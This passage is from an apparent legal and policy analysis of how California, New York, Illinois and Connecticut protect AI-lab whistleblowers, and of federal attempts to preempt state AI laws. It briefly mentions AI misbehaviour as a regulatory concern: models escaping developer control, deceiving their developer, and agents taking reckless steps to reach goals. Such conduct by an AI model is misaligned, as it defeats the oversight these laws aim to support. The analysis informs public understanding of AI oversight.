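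A covered employee can report that the company has violated SB 53's rules for developers, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the 50-casualty or $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident. The risk must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

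She needs reasonable cause for her belief, not proof. Her managers would probably rely on an exception for information publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form. They could say the model only repeats what is in textbooks, and she would have to explain why the model's help goes further than that.

SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. It does not list the state's Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives developers' incident reports. The engineer would do better to call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which an older law requires and SB 53 expressly lets covered employees use.

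A developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents such a report, so her nondisclosure agreement should not stop her. If the company punishes her, she can sue. She only has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A court can grant her temporary relief during the case, and that relief stays in effect if the company appeals.

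The burden of proof could decide many of these cases. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost no one can prove that the firing was retaliation. Under SB 53, a covered employee in such a dispute would still need some evidence linking the firing to the objection, but the company would then bear the heavier burden of proof.

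Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone accused in them. The engineer has two weeks before the release, so her first update could arrive after it.

### What SB 53 changes in version B

In version A, the company's published denial clearly violates SB 53, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the company could hardly use it when her managers had seen the results.

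SB 53 also makes the company's position much weaker in version B. By the day it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. If the engineer's test was part of one of those assessments, a report that describes the tests but omits her findings may well be illegal. The company might argue that a summary need not mention every result, or that her test was not a formal assessment.

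An insider could also base a warning on the company's own safety framework. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities and reduces the risk. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model with dangerous biological abilities until its safeguards work, releasing one with a known way around those safeguards could break that commitment. The attorney general could then seek a penalty even if all the company's public statements were accurate. But the company writes its own thresholds, so its lawyers can word them to leave it broad discretion.

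The summaries aren't due until release day, so part of the violation in version B won't have happened when she calls the hotline two weeks earlier. Her protection against being fired doesn't depend on a violation, because the danger is enough. But the federal trade-secret immunity does depend on one, and a court might not extend it to a violation that hasn't happened yet. She would be safer if she could reasonably argue that the safety report already misleads its readers.

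Without a report from her, the state would probably learn nothing before the release. Developers have 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority about one that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Her finding doesn't count as an incident, since nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. Large developers also send the office summaries of catastrophic risks, usually every three months, but these cover only risks from their own internal use of a model. OpenAI might not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face either. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, so it would probably have counted only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in the way the fourth kind of incident describes.

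### Penalties and the power to stop a release

Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, which apply to large developers and go up to $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company in this group and a far smaller share for the leading ones. A company under pressure to launch might decide to pay the penalty rather than comply.

SB 53 gives nobody the power to delay a model. But the attorney general has older, general powers to subpoena documents and to ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice, and SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. The state could argue that releasing the model without the required results would be unlawful, and ask a court to block the release. This would be an ambitious use of the older law, and two weeks is very little time to prepare the case. The order might also last only until the company corrected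 its report. The company could then sell a model it had openly described as dangerous, unless its framework ruled that out.

### Did late amendments hollow out the protection?

Critics attacked the whistleblower chapter soon after Newsom signed the bill. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards critics had wanted. Earlier drafts had covered contractors and some unpaid advisers, but the final definition would exclude a specialist who found the engineer's result while red-teaming the model under contract.

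Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, saw weaknesses in California's AI law but called it a step forward because it gave employees a secure channel, protected internal reports and made companies post notices of workers' rights.

Defenders of the final text can point out that SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower statute intact and expressly preserves the right of employees outside the narrow definition to report violations of its rules for developers. According to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis for legislators, Assembly amendments of 5 September 2025 added the disclosure and incident-reporting duties to the bill. Under those duties, many more things a developer might do are violations that any employee can report, which makes this defense stronger than it may seem. The colleague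 who found the engineer's results in a shared folder could rely on the general statute in version A and probably in version B.

California law can leave a warning unprotected when the danger breaks no rule. Suppose an employee saw evidence that a model could help an extortionist empty a few hundred bank accounts, and the company had published nothing about it. California's general whistleblower statute requires a violation, and SB 53's whistleblower chapter requires a catastrophic risk, so neither would protect anyone who reported it. Critics who call the chapter's protection an "illusion" are right that it covers few people and few dangers, but the word is too strong for a law that protects the employees most likely to see the worst results and lets them report before anyone is hurt.

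### New York's office and its older whistleblower law

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the changes brought the act closer to California's law but left some large differences. One is a new office that can write rules, housed in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers.

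The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* borrows SB 53's thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and its ban on misleading statements. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's wording is slightly stricter because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe how they approach it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* nonetheless describes the two states' frameworks as identical.

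The rulemaking power may be the most useful part. The office may consider further reporting requirements where these would help safety and transparency, so it could try to make developers tell it about dangerous test results before release. It would not need new legislation to do this, though a developer could challenge the rule as going beyond the Act. Large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in New York, but the filing mainly covers owners, addresses and contacts. The fine for operating without one is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for these companies.

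California and New York both let developers satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved. New York would still get copies of the reports, but the federal rule California approves would not have to require developers to send the state anything, so its Office of Emergency Services could stop hearing about incidents directly.

The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower clause. An insider in New York relies on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects employees, former employees and independent contractors. The section covers reports to a public body about an activity that the worker reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. The danger does not have to threaten 50 people. Workers usually have to try to tell their employer first, but the engineer's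 managers already know. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception among state laws, which mostly protect reports of legal violations, but Illinois' general statute now covers dangers too.

An insider in New York may therefore have better protection than one in San Francisco, even though California wrote a chapter specifically for AI employees. New York's protections help only some insiders, because job protections generally depend on where a person works and many frontier developers have their headquarters in California. New York's duties on developers reach further, covering any model that operates even partly in the state. A Californian engineer could send her evidence to the New York office, but she would probably have to rely on California law if her company fired her.

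### Illinois and the auditors

Illinois has gone further than any other state in having someone qualified check developers' work. When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

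Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and gets access to unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, any material deviations, and the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

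An auditor could help the engineer by confirming that the result existed and that the company had left it out. But the audit checks compliance once a year and does not examine each model before release, so a company could launch her model in February and not face the auditor's questions until December. Officials would also receive a report with the company's redactions. The audit is therefore more useful for confirming an insider's account after a release than for stopping the release.

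The Act's whistleblower section closely follows California's, covering the same narrow group of employees and setting the same catastrophic threshold. An insider can also write to the emergency management agency, which will receive the incident reports that companies must file within 72 hours. The penalties match New York's.

Two details of the Act's drafting could hurt an employee. First, the list of violations that lead to a penalty leaves out retaliation, and the Act gives private people no right to sue. An employee punished for reporting would probably have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the bill also amended to bar retaliation for good-faith reports of violations, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Second, the Act exempts employees' reports from the state's freedom of information law, but the exemption refers, probably by mistake, to reports made under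 section 30, while the whistleblower protections are in section 20. A court might well correct the reference, but an employee can't be sure that her employer would be unable to request her report.

California legislators have also proposed lighter measures on auditing. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Neither version would have required a frontier developer to hire an auditor. A reporting channel like AB 1405's could still help an insider who knew that an auditor had ignored a dangerous result.

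### Connecticut's employee clause

Governor Ned Lamont signed Connecticut's SB 5 in 2026. The law has 39 sections on subjects including companion chatbots and layoff notices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. One section, which took effect on 1 October, concerns whistleblowers at frontier developers that do business in the state.

The whistleblower section of Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) resembles California's SB 53 but offers much less. It bars frontier developers from having a rule, policy or contract that allows retaliation against a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger. It does not plainly forbid the retaliation itself, or name a state office to receive the report. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons and unsupervised attacks or crimes, but not a model that escapes its developer's control. By January 2027,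 large developers must have an anonymous internal reporting channel like the one California requires.

A developer can be fined at most $1,000 per violation. The attorney general can also seek an injunction, which matters more because a judge could order a company to withdraw an illegal policy or perhaps reinstate an employee. Connecticut's law does not require frontier developers to publish test results or report incidents, so the attorney general could defend the engineer's rights but would have no frontier law to enforce over the model.

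CBIA, the state's main business lobby, was pleased to have kept the clause small. Its *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* explains that the group worked with lawmakers to limit the provisions and objected to adding AI rules on top of existing protections for workers who raise safety or legal concerns. That objection is reasonable where the general law already covers warnings about dangers that break no rule, as New York's does, but weaker where the law does not clearly cover them.

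### The engineer's case in four states

The table assumes that the engineer works in the state concerned, that her employer is a large developer, and that the laws due to start in January 2027 are in force.

| State | Version A: false denial | Version B: result left out | Outside recipient | What officials can compel | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Protected | Protected | Attorney general or federal authorities | Published test summaries; documents, by subpoena | $1 million per violation |
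| New York | Protected by the general law | Protected by the general law | Any public agency, including the new office | The same, plus any further reports the office requires by rule | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Protected | Protected | Attorney general, emergency management agency or federal authorities | Published test summaries; yearly audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
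| Connecticut | Probably protected by the general law | Partly protected | None named in the frontier section | Nothing about the model under the frontier section | $1,000 per violation |

In both versions, she can take her warning to state officials in California, New York or Illinois, and each state has a law that the company may have broken. None of the statutes lets an official block the model's release because it is dangerous. To delay the release, an attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the company was about to break a disclosure rule or its own framework.

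### Enforcement so far, and the staff to do it

Of the four states, only California had rules on frontier developers' safety disclosures in force during 2026. Connecticut's clause had been in force for only two months by December, and the New York and Illinois duties had not started, so those three states are unlikely to have an enforcement record yet.

Outsiders can't easily see how California has handled warnings, because incident reports and employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The exemption protects the people who report and keeps dangerous details out of circulation. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly summary, without names, of the employee reports the office has reviewed, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for incidents. These summaries should give the first official count of how many insiders have come forward.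 A low number could mean that the companies were behaving well or that employees didn't trust the channel.

SB 53 sets no deadline for the attorney general to answer an employee. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. Either may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. An attorney general who could not judge a biological-weapons evaluation could therefore send the engineer's file to federal specialists, which may be the quickest way to get an expert opinion. But this would return the file to the federal government, where the engineer has no clear protection if the matter goes no further.

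Regulators in New York and Illinois may find it easier to get funding, because both states charge large developers a share of the cost of running their laws. New York's formula includes indirect costs. Even with so few companies paying, a regulator could hire several well-paid specialists without charging any one company much. California's SB 53 contains no such charge, so the state's offices have to compete for money in the state budget. Connecticut can recover its legal costs from a developer, but only after winning in court.

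None of the four statutes requires an office to hire people who understand frontier models. California's Office of Emergency Services and Illinois' emergency management agency mostly prepare for disasters, and New York's financial regulators are used to examining banks. Illinois addresses part of the problem by requiring companies to pay auditors who have the expertise. In the other states, an official who receives the engineer's test results in 2027 may first have to find someone to explain them.

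### Political backing in the states

Some state leaders say they are acting because the federal government won't. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president were unwilling to pass similar legislation because many were "captive to special interests", according to Capitol News Illinois. The bill had nearly unanimous support in the legislature. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's attempt to discourage state AI laws by executive order, telling a reporter that Illinois was "pretty independent" (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)).

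The same article describes limits to this support. After governors vetoed or derailed broader bills as too hard on the industry, state legislators returned with narrower ones. The laws in California, New York and Illinois fit that pattern, because they require companies to disclose what they know and follow their own plans but let them decide whether to release a model. An attorney general who used these laws to try to block a release would be going further than the legislature chose to.

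Attorneys general themselves asked for more in September 2026. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) announced a letter to Congress from a bipartisan group of 26, including the attorneys general of California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. They wanted immediate federal legislation with:

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts;
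- government-led responses to incidents, with public findings;
- experienced people making critical safety decisions free from pressure for profit;
- international cooperation to pace the technology and prevent harmful superintelligence;
- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal ones.

The letter to Congress is the clearest sign that the officials who would receive an insider's warning take the subject seriously. It is weaker evidence of how they would use their existing powers, because it doesn't commit them to bringing a case. The request for federal testing also suggests that they doubt their own offices could do the technical work.

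The attorneys general wrote that the industry had known for years that its agents behaved dangerously because training rewards models for reaching goals and can lead them to take reckless steps. If so, employees could have warned officials long before the attack on Hugging Face. But none of the five demands in Raoul's summary mentions employees.

The elections of 3 November strengthened the Democrats, who have done the most to defend state AI laws. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats flipped six governorships, giving them 30 and their first majority since 2011, and gained attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. They also took full control of six more state governments. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

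That is a mandate to act on AI, but voters may have been thinking more about electricity bills than biological weapons. Many of the winning candidates had promised action on data centres and digital surveillance. None of the five states with a new Democratic attorney general had a frontier law when Illinois became the third state to pass one in July. Until their legislatures pass one, those attorneys general would have to use general consumer-protection statutes against a developer. Like the FTC Act, those statutes fit version A much better than version B.

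## Attempts to override state AI laws by executive action

The state offices that can receive an insider's warning depend on laws that the federal government might displace. On 11 December 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department, the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to act against state AI laws his administration considered excessive. A year later, no court appears to have struck down a state AI law because of the order. A White House letter to a Utah state senator may have had more effect than the order.

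### Who can displace a state law

Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can displace a state law that is otherwise constitutional. The Supreme Court applied this limit to the president in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to follow an international court's judgment about foreign prisoners, and Texas refused. The Court sided with Texas because Congress had not made the judgment binding on state courts and the president could not do so alone.

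Agencies have more room, but only within the power that Congress delegated to them. The FCC tried to impose its own accounting methods on state officials who set local telephone rates. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled against it because an agency cannot preempt state law unless Congress gives it that power.

A court asked to set aside a state's frontier AI law would consider each kind of preemption. Express preemption is easy to rule out because Congress has passed no statute that displaces these laws. Field preemption is also a weak argument for an administration that has removed federal duties on AI developers and declined to write new ones. For conflict preemption, the government would have to show that obeying California's law makes a developer break a federal law or frustrates a federal purpose, and deregulation makes such a federal law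 harder to find.

An official could answer that a federal decision not to regulate an industry can itself displace state rules. The Supreme Court has accepted this in principle, but in cases about subjects that Congress had already put under an agency's control. Congress has given no agency general control over the safety of frontier models.

### What the order set in motion

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, gives three reasons for acting: fifty sets of state rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups; some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models; and some regulate conduct outside their own borders. The start-up argument is still common. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says conflicting state laws will be costly and hurt start-ups, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls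 for federal AI regulations*. That is a fair worry about chatbot or hiring rules, but a much weaker argument against the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which put most of their duties on the largest developers.

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. The task force could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The Justice Department announced the unit through an internal memorandum on 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026). In October it became part of the DOJ-SITF.

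The Commerce Department had to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified the "onerous" ones. These had to include any law that makes models alter their truthful outputs, and any that may compel developers to disclose or report information in a way that violates the Constitution, especially the First Amendment. An opponent of California's SB 53 could argue that it belongs in the second category. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the evaluation was due by 11 March 2026. It is unclear whether the department ever published it.

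Other parts of the order depend on the evaluation. Trump told the department to make states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some of the money in a broadband programme that Congress created in 2021. The condition covers only funds for purposes other than building networks, and applies only as far as federal law allows. If Commerce has not identified any such states, it cannot exclude any. By mid-June the White House had given no sign of withholding money from any state over its AI laws, according to ABC News.

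The order also directed every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. A state with a law the administration opposes might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts. If California signed one covering SB 53, its attorney general could still read the engineer's file but could not seek a penalty against her company. She could probably still sue over being fired, because that right belongs to her, not the state.

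The order's FCC provision is the one closest to the frontier laws. Within 90 days of Commerce naming the onerous laws, the FCC's chairman was to begin considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard could replace the state duties that an official would enforce in version B, in which the company has left the engineer's result out of its safety report. But without the Commerce evaluation, the 90 days never started. The FCC would also have to show that Congress had given it power over AI models, and its main statute concerns communication by wire and radio. Broadband Breakfast's late-November list of the main federal attempts at preemption did not include an FCC standard.

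The order's exceptions cover child safety, AI computing and data centre infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI, but not catastrophic risk or whistleblower protection. They apply only to the legislative proposal that two presidential advisers were to prepare for Congress, so they do not bind the Justice Department's lawyers. According to ABC News, the White House also said it would not target state laws that seek to prevent fraud and protect consumers and children, but the order's sections on lawsuits and funding contain no such limit.

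### The Colorado case

The order singled out only one state law, Colorado's SB24-205, passed in 2024 and due to take effect on 30 June 2026. It required companies that build or use AI for decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and college admissions to disclose information and prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called the department's move the administration's first litigation against state AI regulation.

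The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violates the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races or sexes. The complaint alleged that this compels discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), presumably on the reasoning that a company can remove such differences only by taking race or sex into account. The department also objected to an exemption for algorithms meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. Representative Brianna Titone, who worked on the law, told GovTech that the lawsuit misread a statute that requires companies not to discriminate.

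An equal protection claim differs from a preemption claim because it relies directly on the Constitution and doesn't require a conflicting federal AI policy. A victory would have threatened other states' anti-bias laws but had little effect on SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which don't require developers to consider anyone's race or sex.

The court never reached the argument. Press accounts disagree about when enforcement of the law stopped, but the date is clear from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), which Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung entered on 27 April. He granted a request that both sides had made together, and he did not rule on whether the law was constitutional. His order has three main terms:

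- Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, may not start enforcement, or even an investigation, over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.
- xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after the state finishes writing its rules.
- The same protection covers any law passed in the 2026 session to replace or amend SB24-205.

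Weiser gave up less than the terms suggest. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) quotes the joint motion, in which he said he had not planned to enforce the law until his office finished its rules, and would not begin writing them until the legislative session ended.

Legislators were already rewriting the law before the federal lawsuit. On 14 May, less than three weeks after the suit, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. Titone said the rewriting had begun during the 2025 special session, before Trump signed his order, with a task force that Polis had convened to find a compromise with the law's opponents. She had an obvious reason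 to deny that outside pressure worked, but the timeline she gave supports her account. The order and the lawsuit may still have weakened the position of legislators who wanted to keep more of the original law.

The agreement shows how a state office could stop being useful to an insider without losing in court. If California's attorney general accepted the same terms for SB 53, the engineer could call the whistleblower hotline and reach officials who had agreed not to investigate her company. Weiser had a good reason to accept because Colorado's law was about to change, but California's attorney general doesn't have that reason.

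### The Minnesota case

Minnesota's legislature voted 197 to 1 to ban AI "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic sexual images. The ban became law on 7 May 2026 and took effect on 1 August, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that xAI's Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

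On 27 July xAI sued over Minnesota's nudify ban, arguing that it restricted speech because of its content and covered too much lawful expression. On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views in a case without joining it. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*, the department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but argued that it reaches further than federal law. That shows preemption only if Congress meant the federal rule to limit how far states could go.

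Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He reasoned that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed before suing, which suggested it did not fear immediate harm, and that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State". He did not consider whether xAI's free speech claim was likely to succeed. The company appealed the same day, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) by AI Challenge Watch, which tracks lawsuits over state AI laws.

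*Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) called the ruling a defeat for the Justice Department too. This is a little strong, because the department had not asked for the injunction and the judge left the constitutional question open. The department's filing is more revealing about which laws the administration will oppose, since it helped a company that was trying to overturn Minnesota's ban, which protects people, including children, from sexual abuse.

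Frank's reasoning about delay could help states defend their frontier AI laws. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so a developer that now asked a court to suspend it would have to explain why it had complied for so long. New York and Illinois signed their laws months before they take effect in January 2027, and a last-minute request to block either would resemble xAI's. Another judge might disagree, though, and a developer's delay would not stop a court from eventually striking down a law as unconstitutional.

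### The FTC's theory of deception

Trump gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the FTC Act preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The commission missed the deadline by almost four months, according to Tech Policy Press's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), and some observers assumed it had dropped the idea once Colorado replaced its law. On 1 July 2026 its two commissioners voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement.

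The FTC starts from the premise that people generally use AI to get accurate answers and predictions. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that a company may therefore be deceiving them if it intentionally steers its model away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state AI law. On this reasoning, a state law that requires such steering would conflict with the FTC Act. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's AI Act as an example and described such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The example was out of date because Polis had signed the act's replacement seven weeks earlier.

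EPIC (2026) answered that the FTC lacks the authority to preempt state laws and had not shown why obeying one would deceive anybody. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, made a similar point about authority in comments published by EFF (2026). They also argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. TechFreedom, a think tank that is often sceptical of technology regulation, also objected in a letter titled *FTC’s AI Policy Statement No Substitute for Rulemaking*.

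The precedents favor EPIC on the FTC's power to preempt. In *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), a federal appeals court struck down an FTC rule that declared certain state restrictions on optometrists unfair, holding that the FTC Act did not let the agency regulate a state acting as a government. That was a full rule, whereas the 2026 document is only guidance. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the FDA's statement that its approval of a drug label preempted state lawsuits, partly because Congress had not authorized the agency to decide that question.

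The FTC could correctly reply that it claims no power to displace state law and is only describing the effect of a statute that Congress wrote. If a state did force companies to deceive their customers, a judge could find a conflict without the FTC's opinion. But the theory has a serious gap. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) describes the proposal as aimed at companies that distort outputs towards "undisclosed" objectives, so a company could obey both governments by telling its users how a state law had changed the model's answers. A conflict would remain only if the state banned that disclosure or the disclosure was not clear enough to correct the misleading impression.

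Comments on the statement closed on 31 July. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) submitted comments on behalf of attorneys general from 20 states and the District of Columbia, including the four states whose frontier laws offer protection or impose regulation in the engineer's case. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed. A final version would not bind a court or repeal a state law, but a company could cite it when a state tried to enforce its law.

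### Could the same arguments reach a frontier safety law?

The administration's court filings and the FTC's proposal have so far concerned bias and sexual images. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois, and neither of its two known interventions involved a whistleblower provision. Some supporters of the order want federal challenges to stay this narrow. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, says a federal framework should distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

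The FTC's theory would be difficult to apply to SB 53, which makes developers publish accurate information about their models and doesn't make the models say anything false. It is also hard to see how a safeguard that stops a model from explaining how to grow a pathogen would deceive users. Even if it keeps a truthful answer from them, they know that the model has refused.

The First Amendment is a more realistic threat to these laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that making it describe its approach to catastrophic risk similarly forces it to state an opinion. The state would answer that test results are facts about a product, like those on a food label, and courts have generally been more willing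 to let governments require companies to disclose such facts.

If the developer won, SB 53's duty to publish test summaries might be struck down, but its ban on retaliation would probably survive because it mostly governs how a company treats its staff. The engineer could still report her bioweapon result without losing her job. But in version B, her company would no longer have broken a disclosure rule, and the attorney general would have little to enforce.

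The order's remaining argument, that states are regulating beyond their borders, is much weaker after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, although most of the farms affected were in other states. A California law that applies to companies selling AI models in the state looks fairly similar.

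### The Utah bill

In the clearest case of federal pressure on a frontier safety measure, the White House used a letter rather than a lawsuit. The letter called Doug Fiefia's Utah bill "unfixable," and the bill later died in the state Senate.

The letter had no legal force, so Utah's senators could still have passed the bill. The bill might have failed without the letter, since state legislatures drop most bills and Utah's regular session lasts only 45 days. But the state Senate's Republican leaders would have had to defy a president of their own party over a bill that few of their voters had heard of, so the letter probably mattered, even if it was not decisive.

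By calling the bill unfixable, the White House implied that no version of it would have been acceptable. If the administration had disliked only the deadline for incident reports or whistleblowers' right to sue, it could have asked for amendments. Its refusal fits badly with the idea that it objects only to Colorado-style rules on bias. The bill's supporters can reasonably treat the letter as a sign that the administration would oppose similar transparency and whistleblower provisions elsewhere.

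### How far legislators have been discouraged

The order does not seem to have discouraged legislators in general. States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by ABC News. After the order, New York finished its frontier AI law, and Connecticut and Illinois passed theirs. Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, told Capitol News Illinois that federal inaction had left states with "no choice but to try to fill in the gaps".

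These figures count the bills legislators introduced, so they would not show whether legislators abandoned or weakened bills beforehand. The pattern of which states have passed laws is more worrying for insiders. California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, which have passed frontier laws, all have Democratic governors and legislatures, and no Republican-led state has yet passed a comparable one. Illinois's bill passed almost unanimously, so not all Republican legislators oppose such laws, but those in Illinois didn't have to worry about being the ones who defied the White House. In states Republicans control, a letter like the one to Utah could be enough to stop a bill.

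The pressure could also affect officials who enforce existing laws, although this would be very hard to see from outside. A state attorney general who acted on the engineer's report could expect the company to raise every available constitutional objection, perhaps with a supporting brief from the Justice Department. The state might win, but the case would take months and the release is two weeks away. An office with a small budget could decide to pursue an easier case. However, 21 attorneys general signed comments on the FTC's proposal, and Minnesota's has so far successfully defended his state's ban.

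## Attempts to override state AI laws by act of Congress

Congress can displace state AI laws outright, which the president and the FTC cannot do. Its members have tried several times since 2025 without passing anything. The first attempt would have frozen state laws for a decade without creating any federal safety duties to replace them. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would take some powers from the states, but it would also let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model, which no state office can do.

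### The ten-year moratorium and the White House framework

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. It exempted laws that removed obstacles to AI and general laws that treated AI like other technology. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas made the ban a condition of new federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, so a state could have kept its laws by giving up the money. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it on 1 July 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

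If the House version had become law, California probably could not have enforced most of SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed three months later. In version B, the engineer would then have had no violation to report.

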